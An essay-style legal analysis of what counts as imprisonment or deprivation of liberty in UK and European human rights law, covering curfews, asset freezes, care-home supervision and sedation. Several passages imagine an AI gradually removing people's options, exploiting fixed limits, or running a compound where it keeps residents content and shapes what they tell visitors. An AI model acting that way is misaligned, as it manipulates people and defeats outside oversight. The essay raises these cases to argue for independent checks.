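While the Home Office considered whether to deport Ibrahima Jalloh, it made him stay at home from 11 pm to 7 am between February 2014 and July 2016. He also had to wear an electronic tag and report to an officer three times a week, according to a case summary by 39 Essex Chambers, a group of barristers. The Home Office had no legal power to impose the curfew, and Jalloh sued for false imprisonment and won in every court. The UK Human Rights Blog's *False imprisonment not synonymous with breach of right to liberty* (2020) gives his damages as £4,000, or about £4.50 for each of nearly 900 nights.

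Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous court, held that the essence of imprisonment is that another person makes you stay in a particular place. She accepted that a captor could do this with walls or guards, or with threats of force or legal process (Temple Garden Chambers, 2020). Jalloh could physically have opened his front door. He stayed in because his tag would have signalled his absence, so his compliance was enforced rather than voluntary. One of the judges in *Bird v Jones* had used a similar example, in which a constable tells a man to come along and the man goes without being touched, knowing he has no choice.

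The government asked the court to bring the common law into line with article 5, so that a curfew as mild as Jalloh's would no longer count as imprisonment, but the judges refused. According to 11KBW, Hale thought the change would be a retrograde step because it would narrow the classic understanding of imprisonment by importing the Convention's "much more nuanced" concept.

The table orders the curfew cases by how many of the week's 168 hours each person had to spend indoors. It includes Trijonis, a Lithuanian whose case Bingham and Hoffmann both discussed. For sixteen months he had to stay at home on weekday nights and all weekend, but he could go to work and meet anyone he liked.

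| Person | Hours indoors each week | Other conditions | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalloh (2020) | 56 | Tag, fixed address, reporting three times a week | False imprisonment at common law |
| Guzzardi (1980) | 63 | A small part of an island, little company | Deprivation of liberty |
| E (2007) | 84 | Some visitors, no limit on where he went by day | Restriction only |
| AF (2007) | 98 | Control order with a 14-hour curfew | Restriction only |
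| Trijonis (2005) | 108 | Free to work and meet people | Restriction only |
| AP (2010) | 112 | About 150 miles from his family | Deprivation of liberty |
| JJ and others (2007) | 126 | Alone in small flats, Home Office approval for visitors | Deprivation of liberty |

In the Convention cases, the people who won seem to differ from those who lost in how isolated they were and how much of their time outside curfew somebody else controlled. The number of hours confined does not explain the outcomes by itself. Guzzardi won and Trijonis lost, although Guzzardi spent far less time indoors. AP, who also won, had just four more hours of curfew a week than Trijonis.

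The two tests differ partly in what judges look at. Under the common law, they decide whether the restraint was complete during the hours of confinement. Jalloh's daytime freedom did not matter, just as locking someone in a cupboard for an hour is still imprisonment if you let them out afterwards. Under article 5, judges usually look at the whole pattern of a person's life, so free days can outweigh confined nights. Trijonis had to stay at home for sixty consecutive hours every weekend, and an English court following *Jalloh* would very probably have called that imprisonment.

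Hoffmann explained in *JJ* that the Convention protects liberty, under article 5, more strongly than most other rights. A state can justify interfering with someone's privacy or freedom of association by showing that national security requires it, but it cannot justify a deprivation of liberty that way. Outside the cases listed in article 5, it can detain people only by suspending the article in a grave emergency. Judges therefore have a reason to define deprivation of liberty narrowly.

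The definition of imprisonment matters much less at common law, because Parliament can create the lawful authority that defeats a claim. A wide definition mainly requires officials to have a legal power before they confine anyone, and the Home Office lost to Jalloh because it had no power to impose his curfew.

A designer who gave an AI the rule "do not imprison" would have to make the same choice. If the rule had no exceptions, "imprison" would need a narrow meaning, or the system could do very little. If the rule meant "do not confine anyone without authority", it could use the common law's wide meaning, but the designer would have to say who could give that authority.

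### Nowhere to go and no way to pay

For Coleridge, imprisonment required a boundary that the person could not cross, even if it was invisible. Some restrictions have no boundary. In *HM Treasury v Ahmed* (2010), the UK Supreme Court considered orders that froze the assets of people whom the Treasury suspected of supporting terrorism. These people could not use their own money without a licence, and anyone who gave them money without one committed a crime. They could legally leave home and travel by train, but they needed a lawful way to pay for the ticket.

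Lord Hope wrote that it was no exaggeration to call these people "effectively prisoners of the state". He said that without funds their freedom of movement was severely restricted, and that the effect on them and their families could be devastating. But the case was about whether the Treasury had the power to make the orders, not whether anyone had been imprisoned. The court struck down the main order because Parliament had not authorised anything so drastic. About two weeks later, Parliament passed an emergency law that kept the freezes in place.

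Hope's word "effectively" matters because a claim under article 5 would have been doubtful. Brown recalls in *AP* that Lord Bingham, in the case about E, called confinement the "core element" of a deprivation of liberty, which other restrictions could add to but not replace. The people in *Ahmed* had no curfew or assigned address, so there was no confinement for their poverty to add to.

American sanctions have since put judges in a similar position. In 2025 the US government began sanctioning judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court because it objected to the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders and its investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. The sanctions freeze any property the officials have in the United States and forbid American people and companies to do business with them. By December 2025, the government had sanctioned eight judges and three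 prosecutors.

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the panel that issued the warrants, described the effects to Le Monde in November 2025. American companies, including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking for a hotel in France a few hours after he made it. He compared life under sanctions to being sent back to the 1990s. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards and that e-books she had bought had disappeared from her device.

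A claim of false imprisonment by these judges would fail at once, because nobody is holding them anywhere. They can still walk around The Hague and travel across Europe, though travel is harder than before. Some of their losses also matter more than others, since a person can live without e-books more easily than without a bank card.

The three accounts of freedom better capture what has happened to the listed judges. On the negative account, the US government has obstructed many of their ordinary purchases, some far from American territory. An options-based account would count the lost purchases, and would give more weight to the loss of a payment card because so many other options depend on it. Defenders of non-domination would look at who can add or remove a name and whether the judges have any effective way to challenge the decision. They would also notice that the court's other judges,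 who have lost nothing so far, face the threat of being listed.

### One option at a time

Guillou's accounts closed within a fairly short time, which made the pattern easy to see. The pattern would be harder to notice if each loss were small and came long after the one before. Suppose ten roads lead out of a village, and a landowner closes one every month. Under the rule in *Bird v Jones*, he imprisons nobody until he closes the tenth road, when he imprisons the whole village, although that road may be no wider than the others.

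This result is better than it may appear. Judges look for a remaining way out, so the landowner gains nothing by closing the roads slowly. He would be just as responsible if floods had washed away the first nine and he had closed only the last. The rule's weakness is that he can close nine roads without imprisoning anyone, even if the only way left is a mountain track that the old and the sick cannot use. On Pettit's account, if nobody could stop him, he dominated the villagers before he closed any road.

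Someone who wanted to defend a long series of removals could argue like this:

1. Taking away one trivial option never turns a free person into a prisoner.
2. Each removal takes away one trivial option.
3. So no number of removals turns a free person into a prisoner.

This argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps of sand, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The conclusion must be wrong, because small losses add up. If every step removes 2 per cent of the remaining options, a hundred steps leave about 13 per cent, though it is hard to say how options should be counted. The first premise is the doubtful one. Someone can become a prisoner even if it is impossible to name the step at which it happened.

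The majority in *Guzzardi* avoided the puzzle by judging the man's situation as a whole, without requiring any single restriction to be serious enough. Those restrictions all applied at once, but the same method should work for restrictions that build up over years, provided there is a fixed point of comparison. Bingham compared the lives of the men in *JJ* with the lives they would have been leading without the orders. If an official compared each month only with the month before, every change would look trivial, however little freedom the person had left.

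Somebody also has to add the losses together. Italy imposed every restriction on Guzzardi, so the court knew whose conduct to assess. A bank, a hotel website and a bookseller each withdrew one service from the judges in The Hague. None of these companies did anything resembling detention, but the US government's order connects their decisions. If twenty companies had each dropped the same customer for their own reasons, he might have lost as much, but it would be hard to say that anyone had confined him. An AI that planned a long series of removals would be more like Italy than like the twenty companies, provided somebody could find out that the removals had a common source.

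A fixed threshold is easy to apply. If the law forbids curfews of more than 16 hours, officials know what they may do, and a person under a curfew can check it with a clock. But people who want to restrict someone can go up to the limit and then look for other means. Something like this happened to AP. Brown suggested his 16-hour limit in October 2007, and in January 2008 the Home Secretary gave AP a 16-hour curfew. In April she moved him to the Midlands. The trial judge cancelled the move in August, and the next day the Home Secretary issued a new order that cut the curfew to 14 hours and kept him in the Midlands. She may have thought each order necessary for public safety, and she was entitled to act within the law as she understood it. An AI with a reason to keep people in place could also go up to a numerical limit and then restrict whatever the limit did not cover.

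Weighing everything together makes this much harder, but it gives people less guidance. Hoffmann complained that if judges must consider every factor without knowing what they are trying to find out, they have "no directions at all". The judges' disagreements give him some support. They split eleven to seven over Guzzardi and three to two over JJ, and AP won, lost and won again on the same facts. Judges can at least hear both sides and publish their reasons. An official or an AI that applied the test to its own conduct would have nobody to contradict it when deciding whether its restrictions had gone too far.

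After *AP*, the British courts more or less combined the two approaches. Very long curfews were unlawful whatever else an order contained, short ones were probably safe, and judges weighed everything together for those in between. It would make sense for a rule that an AI must follow to treat the number only as a ceiling, so that staying under it would never be enough to show that the restrictions were acceptable.

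None of this would bring the frozen bank accounts within the rule, since even the multifactorial test requires some confinement. Hoffmann would object to dropping that requirement and calling any severe loss of options imprisonment, because the word would then lose its force. He thought the right not to be locked up without trial was too precious to give up for anything short of the survival of the state, but that it could be this strong only if it was limited to actual imprisonment and things very close to it. If it also covered cancelled hotel bookings, governments would constantly need to override it and would get used to doing so. An AI under a rule that broad would need an exception almost every time it refused someone a loan or closed a dangerous bridge.

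If "imprison" has a narrow meaning, people may treat whatever falls outside it as permitted. The Convention deals with this by protecting privacy, property and, in countries that have ratified Protocol No. 4, freedom of movement as separate rights, which states can restrict only with good enough reasons. Lord Hope could say that the Treasury's orders had made people effectively prisoners, and strike down the main order, without having to find that anyone was in prison. A designer who wanted an AI to respect people like Guillou would do better to copy this arrangement, adding a second rule against cutting people off from what they need to live an ordinary life, than to stretch the word "imprison" to cover things like a cancelled hotel room.

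## Content residents in supervised care: the UK ruling of 2014 and its reversal in 2026

Guzzardi and the men under control orders challenged their restrictions in court. Many people in care homes and supported housing live under constant supervision and could not leave if they tried, yet seem happy where they are. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that their happiness had no bearing on whether they were deprived of liberty. In June 2026 the same court overruled that decision and held that a resident who is happy will usually not be deprived of liberty.

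### MIG, MEG and P

The 2014 case, usually called *Cheshire West* after one of the councils involved, was about two teenage sisters and a man in his late thirties. The courts called them MIG, MEG and P. All three lacked legal capacity to decide where to live. In UK law, this means a mental impairment left them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision.

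MIG, the older sister, had a moderate to severe learning disability and problems with her sight and hearing. She lived with a foster mother, whom she thought of as "Mummy", and went to college every day in term time. Nobody locked her in, and she took no medication. She needed help crossing the road because she did not recognise danger. She had never tried to go out alone, but her foster mother would have stopped her if she had.

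MEG had milder disabilities but lived under stricter arrangements, in a small NHS home with three other young people. Staff gave her tranquillisers for anxiety and sometimes restrained her during outbursts against the other residents. They went with her whenever she left the home. She had a full social life and showed no wish to go out by herself.

P had cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome. He lived with his mother until he was 37, then moved to a staffed bungalow near her home. He saw his family regularly and went to a day centre five days a week, but he could not go anywhere without staff. He had a habit of eating his continence pads, and staff sometimes had to hold him while they took the pieces out of his mouth.

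The lower courts disagreed about whom to compare the residents with. The first judge in the sisters' case, Mrs Justice Parker, found no deprivation of liberty because she thought their disabilities, not their carers, limited their freedom. The first judge in P's case found that the staff's control over his life did deprive him of liberty. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, saying the judge should have compared P with someone who had the same disabilities and lived in an ordinary family home.

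### A gilded cage

Lady Hale, who later wrote the judgment in *Jalloh*, rejected that comparison. She relied on a 2004 decision of the European Court of Human Rights about HL, an autistic man whom doctors had kept in hospital without formally detaining him. HL had never tried to leave, but the court found that he had been deprived of his liberty because he was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Hale adopted these two conditions as her test, which she called the acid test.

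Lady Hale reasoned that liberty must mean the same thing for everyone. She argued that she would be deprived of her liberty if she had to live in a particular place under constant monitoring and could not move away or go out without an escort. The same arrangements must therefore deprive a disabled person of theirs, however comfortable the place was. "A gilded cage is still a cage," she wrote. On this reasoning, it did not matter whether residents objected, how normal their home was or why they had been placed there.

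According to the UK Supreme Court's *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council* (2014), a summary of the decision, all seven judges agreed that P was deprived of his liberty, but they split four to three on whether MIG and her sister were too. The dissenters thought the sisters' care was no more confining than their safety required. They doubted that anyone using ordinary language would say people living happily in a home like MIG's were deprived of their liberty.

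Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, quotes a remark by Lord Kerr, one of the majority, that liberty "does not depend on one's disposition to exploit one's freedom". The same is true of Locke's man in the locked room. Berlin would also have called MIG unfree to go out alone, since her foster mother would have stopped her, while on Hobbes's view she had lost nothing she wanted. An options-based account has to count both the options that her foster mother's supervision removed and those it added. It ruled out walks alone, but it also got her to college and on holiday, which she could not have managed by herself.

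Defenders of non-domination would ask whether anyone could check what her carers decided. Hale had the same practical concern. She thought people as vulnerable as these three needed a periodic independent check on their care, so judges should err on the side of caution and treat such cases as deprivation of liberty.

### From 13,700 referrals to 332,455

In England and Wales, a hospital or care home that deprives a resident of liberty needs authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. Assessors from outside the home check whether the resident lacks capacity and whether detention is in their best interests. The resident also has a representative and can have a court review the decision. For people in foster homes or supported housing, only the Court of Protection, which decides cases about people who lack capacity, can authorise the deprivation of liberty.

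The government had designed the scheme for a few thousand applications a year. Sales and Simler report 13,700 referrals in the year before *Cheshire West* and 332,455 in England in 2023–24, by which time 123,790 cases were waiting. The acid test applied to an estimated 400,000 or more people across the UK. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, estimated in 2017 that full compliance would cost £2.2 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of NHS England's budget.

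Councils fell far short of full compliance. In 2015–16, councils in England completed 43 per cent of the referrals they received, and only 29 per cent of those within the time limit, so they completed about one referral in eight on time. Some people died before their assessment had started. If the acid test was right, hundreds of thousands of people were unlawfully detained because councils had not processed their forms.

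The assessments could also upset people. Officials had to collect details of residents' diagnoses, behaviour and family relationships and share them with the panel or court that gave the authorisation. A parliamentary committee reported in 2018 that some families were distressed to learn that their relatives counted as deprived of liberty in law. Lucy Series, who studies social care law, called it a paradox that the state could put people in this category even when they were happy at home and did not want to leave.

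These are good reasons to simplify the checks, as Hale had suggested in 2014. Parliament passed a simpler scheme in 2019, but it was still not in force when the Supreme Court returned to the question. The backlog is therefore weak evidence that Hale had misread article 5.

### Why seven justices overruled it

The new case came from Northern Ireland, where the health minister wanted to change the code of practice for carers. The new code would let residents without legal capacity consent to confinement by expressing positive feelings about it. The Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether this would be compatible with article 5, so the justices had to answer without considering a particular resident's case. One of the seven justices was Lord Hodge, who had dissented in 2014.

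Sales and Simler first argued that, because the mental capacity laws are linked to article 5, British judges must follow the European Court on what deprivation of liberty means. For decades that court had used the multifactorial test from *Guzzardi*, including in care cases, and it had never adopted an acid test. The two judges accepted that a person might have to meet the acid test to be deprived of liberty, but held that meeting it was not enough. They had already found the precedent wrong, and treated the costs and delays as a further reason to depart from it.

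In borderline cases, they said, judges should ask how close the person's situation is to confinement in a prison cell. So it matters how normal a home is. The parties found no case in which the European Court had held that someone living in their own home was deprived of liberty. Sales and Simler thought someone could be deprived of liberty at home, but only under more severe restrictions, such as a combination of restraint, medication and seclusion.

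The purpose of a restriction could also matter, though it could not decide a case by itself. The justices relied partly on *Austin*, in which the European Court held that London police had not deprived people of liberty by keeping a crowd inside a cordon to prevent serious injuries during a violent demonstration. Lord Neuberger had used *Austin* in 2014 to support the opposite view, because the European judges also wrote that an aim of protecting or caring for someone has "no bearing" on whether that person is deprived of liberty. Sales and Simler read this as meaning only that a good purpose is not a sufficient answer, which is a possible reading but not the most natural one.

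In 2014, everyone had assumed that people without legal capacity could not validly consent to their confinement. Sales and Simler's most important step was to hold that valid consent under article 5 is separate from legal capacity and depends on what a person actually understands and feels. Someone may be unable to weigh one care plan against another and still know whether she is happy where she lives. They argued that if she can express this, respect for her dignity requires others to take it seriously.

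They drew support from the case of a Latvian man, Mihailovs, whose wife was his legal guardian and had put him in a care home. He objected to the first home, and the European Court found that he was deprived of liberty there. He later moved to a second home, said he was satisfied with it and refused to leave. The court held that he had tacitly agreed to stay there and was not deprived of liberty.

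This comparison is of limited help because the second home was an open institution, which Mihailovs had been able to leave for periods of time. The justices also relied on the case of an elderly Swiss woman who came to accept her care home, but she could move freely there. HL had no such freedom, and the European Court decided in his favour although he never objected. Sales and Simler explained his case partly by his sedation and partly by the hospital's readiness to detain him formally if he tried to leave. MIG's foster mother was just as ready to stop her leaving, although she did not have a hospital's legal powers. The European cases therefore seem to support giving weight to contentment mainly when a home is fairly open.

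The justices said that mere compliance may not be enough to show consent, and that nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about how a resident feels. The draft Northern Irish code calls for evidence of a positive attitude, such as a resident regularly saying she likes where she lives or seeming keen to return after a trip away. Those confining her must be able to explain at any time why they think she consents, and they must review this at least once a year.

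### The sisters reclassified

Sales and Simler then reconsidered the cases of the three people from the 2014 ruling. They concluded that MIG had not been deprived of her liberty, because she was happy with her foster mother and her life was as close to normal as possible. They reached the same conclusion about MEG, even though she was given tranquillisers and sometimes restrained. They thought that she was generally happy in the home despite her outbursts, and that staff supervised her to meet her needs.

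The 2026 court left P's case open because it had heard no argument about him and all seven judges in 2014 had agreed that he was deprived of liberty. But it doubted that he had been deprived of liberty while he lived with his mother, and the arrangements at the bungalow were much the same. It had "some sympathy" with the Court of Appeal's view that he was not deprived of liberty at the bungalow either.

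The justices were more confident about the sisters' feelings than the evidence warranted. Parker had called the sisters' wishes "manifest and clearly expressed", but she had neither met them nor visited their homes. Hale thought that both were probably unable to express a view. In 2026 the justices worked from the same record and preferred Parker's account. If senior judges can disagree about whether two people had expressed any view, care workers will sometimes find it very hard to tell contentment from resignation.

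### The charities and the critics

In the case, Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society had argued for keeping the acid test. In Mind's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’*, the three charities say that the ruling takes protection away from potentially hundreds of thousands of people and makes abuse easier to hide. They warn that the law may now treat passive residents as consenting, even if staff restrain or sedate them. Their warning goes further than the judgment, in which the justices said that compliance may carry little weight, particularly when a resident is given sedatives. But the charities may be right about what will happen in practice, since the people running a placement will often be the first to decide whether a resident is content.

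Oliver Lewis, a barrister who represented the charities, warned in the International Bar Association's *Rule of law* that a resident might seem to consent because somebody has pressured her, or because she depends on a carer and is afraid to say what she wants. Hft, a learning disability charity, objected that people should not lose legal safeguards simply because they appear content.

The charities had also made a more technical argument in court, which is harder to answer. Many of the European cases involved people whose legal capacity a court had removed altogether, so the judges had reason to ask whether those people could still understand a particular placement. British assessors consider one decision at a time. If they find that a woman cannot decide about her present care arrangements, they have already answered the question the European judges were asking. Wells, who lectures in constitutional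 law at the University of Kent, argues similarly that treating her contentment as consent ignores the capacity that gives consent its meaning.

Sales and Simler would reply, correctly, that knowing whether you are happy is much easier than assessing a care plan. But being happy in a place is different from agreeing that someone may keep you there. Under the draft code, a resident who consents in the ordinary way must understand that she is being confined. A resident who lacks capacity only needs to show positive feelings about her arrangements, so she could count as consenting to her confinement without knowing about it.

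Wells's broader complaint is about arbitrary power. He compares the safeguards to habeas corpus, the court procedure that makes a jailer justify a detention. Assessors and advocates demanded reasons on behalf of residents who could not ask for a judge themselves. If carers decide that a resident is content, there is officially no deprivation of liberty for anyone to justify or challenge. The people with power over the resident therefore help to decide whether the law limits that power. Wells bases his argument on Magna Carta and the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, but Pettit would recognise this as domination.

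The justices had considered the loss of safeguards and thought other rights would protect these residents. Article 8 still protects their private and family life, and other articles protect their right to life and prohibit inhuman treatment. Carers must act in their best interests. Councils must investigate concerns about safety and are expected to review support plans at least once a year. Sales and Simler thought such measures could protect people less intrusively than article 5 does. They called Hale's policy reason overstated and said a need for safeguards could not, in any case, change what "deprivation of liberty" means.

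That last point is correct as a matter of interpretation, but it does not show that the remaining protection is adequate. When the acid test applied, the law required an independent check even if nobody had complained, and article 5 gave the resident a right to a quick court decision. The Official Solicitor, who represents people without capacity when nobody else can, warned the justices that residents who seemed to consent could lose this access to a court.

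Others welcomed the decision. In a title collected in the Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Commentary on the UK Supreme Court case about deprivation of liberty*, Lorraine Currie, a mental capacity consultant, describes the ruling as an opportunity to return to common sense. The decision can also be defended on principle. Under the acid test, nothing MIG said about her home could affect whether the law regarded her as detained there, which is a poor way to respect her.

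The ruling took effect at once. *AGNI [2026] UKSC 16* (2026), a note sent to judges of the Court of Protection the same day, states that *Cheshire West* "cannot be followed" and promises more specific guidance. The UK government has explained the change on a guidance page, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*. In Northern Ireland, the minister may issue his new code, but officials must first revise the draft, which still tells carers that a resident's compliance and the purpose of the confinement are irrelevant.

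### An overseer that can make people content

The justices ruled on care, so applying their reasoning to a captor who deliberately keeps people content is an inference. Suppose an AI runs a pleasant residential compound. It watches the residents constantly and would stop anyone who tried to leave, but nobody tries because it keeps them happy.

This is confinement under the 2014 test. An inspector could establish it without asking how the residents feel, and the AI could not change the finding by improving their mood. A resident with full legal capacity could still consent to stay, and then there would be no deprivation of liberty, but Lord Neuberger said such consent must be "freely and properly given".

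Under the 2026 test, the residents' contentment would carry great weight and the pleasant surroundings would also count in the AI's favour, so the answer would depend largely on how the contentment arose. When Sales and Simler discussed MEG's tranquillisers, they pointed out that nobody had given them to her to stop her forming a view about where she lived. By the same reasoning, a judge should discount contentment that an overseer has produced to prevent objections, whether through drugs, threats or lies about life outside. The justices did not say this about methods other than medication, but it fits their concern with coercion and with serious doubt about what a person wants.

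It is harder to know what to do if the AI uses none of these methods. Good care homes also try to make their residents content, with kind staff and decent food, and nobody thinks that this makes the residents' happiness suspect. The AI might do the same things much better, and also change the subject whenever somebody mentioned moving away. Elster's test for adaptive preferences suggests opening the door to see who stays. That would be dangerous for someone like MIG, but a safer version is to see whether a resident is keen to come home after a trip, an example the draft code gives. An overseer that never allowed trips would not have this evidence, so its residents' contentment should count for less.

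Somebody also has to find out what the residents feel. In an ordinary care home, relatives and visiting professionals may notice if staff have misjudged a resident, although they have missed serious abuse in the past. An overseer that could shape people's feelings could probably also shape what they told visitors. Wells's objection is therefore more serious for this kind of overseer than for MIG's foster mother.

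The acid test would be too broad as a complete ban. An AI that could never supervise people continuously and stop them from leaving could not look after MIG, who might have walked into traffic. Hale wanted MIG's supervision to continue, with regular independent checks on the arrangements. A designer could likewise use the acid test to decide when an AI must let outsiders examine how it treats the people in its care. The outsiders could then weigh everything together, including how the residents came to be so content.

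## Patients kept in place by sedation

The 2026 ruling gives great weight to how people feel about where they live. Sedation can stop them from having those feelings, or at least from showing them. The best-known British example is HL, the autistic man from whose case Lady Hale took the two conditions of her acid test.

### HL at Bournewood

HL could not speak, and his understanding was severely limited. He lived in Bournewood Hospital, in Surrey, for more than thirty years from the age of 13. In 1994 the hospital discharged him on a trial basis to two paid carers, Mr and Mrs E, who came to regard him as one of the family.

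On 22 July 1997 he became agitated at his day centre, hitting his head and banging it against a wall. Staff could not reach his carers. A dose of diazepam had no effect, so a local doctor gave him another sedative, and an ambulance took him to hospital. The psychiatrists there considered detaining him under the Mental Health Act 1983, which would have given him the right to apply to a tribunal. They decided against it because he was "quite compliant" and had not tried to run away. His consultant later said she would certainly have detained him if he had resisted.

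The hospital discouraged his carers from visiting, partly so that he would not think he could go home with them, and they did not see him until November. Nurses kept him under continuous observation, and staff sedated him regularly. His carers had seldom given him drugs, and then only in very small doses.

A cousin sued on HL's behalf. On 29 October the Court of Appeal indicated that HL would win, and the hospital formally detained him the same day, which gave him the legal safeguards he had lacked for three months. His lawyers applied to a tribunal, independent psychiatrists reported that he did not need to be in hospital, and by 5 December he was back with his carers. The hospital's team had also decided that he was settled enough to leave, but formal detention probably got him home sooner. Assessors who later investigated a complaint found it hard to see why he had not gone home the day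 after he arrived.

### Actual and potential restraint

The Court of Appeal held that a person is detained if those in charge of a building intend not to let him leave and are able to stop him. It awarded HL £1. The body that monitored the Mental Health Act estimated that this definition would add 22,000 to the roughly 13,000 patients detained in hospitals on any given day. The hospital appealed.

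In the House of Lords' *In re L* (1998), all five judges found for the hospital but split three to two on whether it had detained HL. Lord Goff, for the majority, said that false imprisonment requires actual restraint. HL was on an unlocked ward and had never tried to leave, and the consultant's readiness to detain him was only a contingency plan. Goff accepted that the ambulance journey would have been imprisonment if it had not been justified, but he thought it was justified by the common-law doctrine of necessity, which lets people act in the best interests of someone who cannot decide for himself.

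Goff took his distinction from the case of Meering, who waited in his employer's office without knowing that policemen were ready to stop him leaving. Goff thought that a guard outside the door made the restraint actual. It is hard to see why the same was not true of HL, whose nurses had orders to watch him continuously, since in both cases people stood ready to stop a man who had not tried to leave. HL was also given drugs that made him less likely to try, and nothing similar had been done to Meering.

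Lord Steyn called the idea that HL was free to go "a fairy tale" and thought that regular sedation had kept him "tractable". The hospital's lawyers had suggested that nobody could detain a man who lacked the capacity to agree or refuse, and Steyn answered that people can be detained while drugged or unconscious. Lord Nolan rejected a different argument, that HL's illness, not the staff, was keeping him there. He pointed out that HL's carers wanted him back and the hospital would not release him. If that was not detention, nobody could require the hospital to justify it.

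Nolan and Steyn still agreed that necessity made the detention lawful. Steyn did so reluctantly, because this conclusion left patients like HL with none of the safeguards that formally detained patients had.

In *H.L. v. the United Kingdom* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights did not consider the difference between actual and conditional restraint to be of central importance. It relied mainly on the staff's "complete and effective control" over HL's care and movements. The two sides disagreed about whether the ward had been locked, but the court said this would not decide the case. It accepted that the doctors had acted in good faith and had medical grounds to admit him. The UK lost because the doctrine of necessity had no procedural rules on who could propose an admission, for what purpose or for how long, so the hospital's staff decided everything themselves. HL also had no adequate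 way to challenge his detention in court.

The Strasbourg judges mentioned sedation only briefly in their reasons. In 2026 Sales and Simler gave it a larger role, which makes HL's case easier to reconcile with their view that contentment usually counts as consent. Steyn's account of the facts supports them, but the 2004 judgment would probably have been the same even if HL had taken no drugs in hospital, because staff controlled his contacts and would not let him go home.

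### Maria Ferreira in intensive care

Intensive care doctors routinely sedate patients. If this always counted as detention, hospitals would need legal authority to detain a very large number of patients who cannot consent. The Court of Appeal considered this problem in the case of Maria Ferreira, a woman with Down's syndrome who went into King's College Hospital, London, in 2013 with breathing difficulties. Mental Health Law Online's *R (Ferreira) v HM Senior Coroner for Inner South London* (2017) recounts that doctors sedated her, put a tube into her airway, and put a mitten on one hand to stop her pulling the tube out. She dislodged the tube anyway, her heart stopped, and she died. Her sister argued that Maria had died in "state detention", which would have entitled the family to an inquest with a jury.

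Lady Justice Arden, giving the court's judgment, held that Maria had not been detained. She accepted that sedation may be the "immediate cause" of an intensive care patient's inability to leave, but said that the "real cause" is the illness (quoted in 39 Essex Chambers, *R (Ferreira) v HM Senior Coroner for Inner South London and others*, 2017).

This is not very convincing as an account of causes. Maria's illness explains why doctors sedated her, but HL's agitation also explains why a doctor sedated him, and Lord Nolan refused to conclude that HL's illness kept him in hospital. Arden's other reason is better. She found that Maria had received much the same treatment as anyone with the same physical illness. By contrast, a man with HL's bruises but without his disabilities could have asked to go home, and the hospital would have had to let him.

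Arden also limited this reasoning, which does not apply if the state wrongly caused the patient's condition, or if doctors could not properly give the same treatment to a person of sound mind. She contrasted Maria's case with one that did need a court's authority, in which a hospital wanted to keep a mentally ill woman in a delivery suite and might have performed a caesarean against her will.

39 Essex Chambers observed that the court was content to rely on the good faith of intensive care doctors, whereas *Cheshire West* had required independent checks. Lady Hale herself seems to have seen no conflict, since she was one of three Supreme Court judges who refused permission to appeal, saying that Arden's court was right for each of the reasons it gave.

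### Waking up

Sales and Simler returned to unconscious patients in 2026. They began with people who cannot move, ask for help or show any feeling because of severe dementia, a stroke or a head injury. In their view, such people have no physical liberty to exercise, whatever the conditions of their care, and no will for anyone to override, so it makes no sense to say that somebody has deprived them of liberty.

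They took a different view of people who are only temporarily unconscious. A prisoner is still a prisoner while asleep or under anaesthetic. For a patient on sedating drugs, judges should consider what would realistically happen if the patient recovered or the treatment stopped. If staff would then prevent the patient from leaving, and the patient clearly would not consent to being there, this points strongly towards a deprivation of liberty.

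The two judges presume that an unconscious person receiving ordinary medical care is not detained. Evidence of actual detention can rebut this presumption, and so can an established pattern of behaviour showing that the patient objects or would object. The woman in *Storck*, the German case behind the three-part test, had shown such a pattern by trying several times to escape from a locked psychiatric clinic, where staff medicated her by force. The Strasbourg judges held that they could not treat her as having agreed to stay, even if strong drugs had left her unable to consent.

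But a patient whom staff sedate from the first day cannot establish a pattern of objecting. HL never objected to anything except a few medical tests. Sales and Simler partly answer this by also considering why staff gave the drug. They say it would clearly be relevant if staff made someone unconscious or nearly so to keep them compliant, and so avoided other restraints that the person would probably object to. They add that medication which suppresses a person's ability to express wishes is likely to support a finding of confinement, especially if staff use force to give it.

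### Antipsychotics in care homes

Under US federal rules, nursing home residents have a right to be free from chemical restraint, meaning drugs used for discipline or convenience and not to treat medical symptoms. This definition depends on why staff gave a drug, which can be very hard to find out. Much of the concern is about antipsychotics, which were developed for illnesses such as schizophrenia but can also make people with dementia drowsy and quiet.

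In 2009 the psychiatrist Sube Banerjee reviewed the use of antipsychotics in people with dementia for the UK government. He estimated that about 180,000 people with dementia were taking the drugs each year, that at most 36,000 benefited, and that the drugs caused about 1,800 additional deaths. In 2018 Human Rights Watch estimated that, in an average week, American nursing homes gave antipsychotics to more than 179,000 residents who had no diagnosis for which the drugs were approved.

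American regulators publish how many of each nursing home's residents take antipsychotics, but they leave out residents with schizophrenia. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that the number of residents whom homes recorded as having schizophrenia, but whose Medicare records showed no such diagnosis, had risen by 194 per cent between 2015 and 2019. Some of these may have been honest errors, but homes had a reason to record the diagnosis, because it removed residents on antipsychotics from the published count.

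These figures show that these drugs are common among people who could rarely leave on their own, and that the paperwork is poor evidence of why they receive them. None of the figures counts people whom staff drugged to keep them in place. A doctor may prescribe an antipsychotic without an approved diagnosis while honestly trying to relieve distress, and the same dose may both calm a resident and save the staff trouble.

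A drug's effect is often easier to check than its purpose. Sales and Simler relied on both in MEG's case, and noted that her tranquillisers did not seem to have stopped her from forming a view about her home. A doctor who doubted this could carefully lower the dose and see whether she began to object.

### "Mere inability is not lack of freedom"

The former judge Anselm Eldergill wrote this sentence, which Sales and Simler quote with approval. He was writing about people in the final stages of dementia, who can no longer form the idea of swallowing, let alone of leaving. The two judges apply the same reasoning to SM, a 12-year-old with such profound disabilities that she responded like a baby of a few months. Her carers supervised her constantly to look after her, not to stop her leaving, which she could neither do nor want to do.

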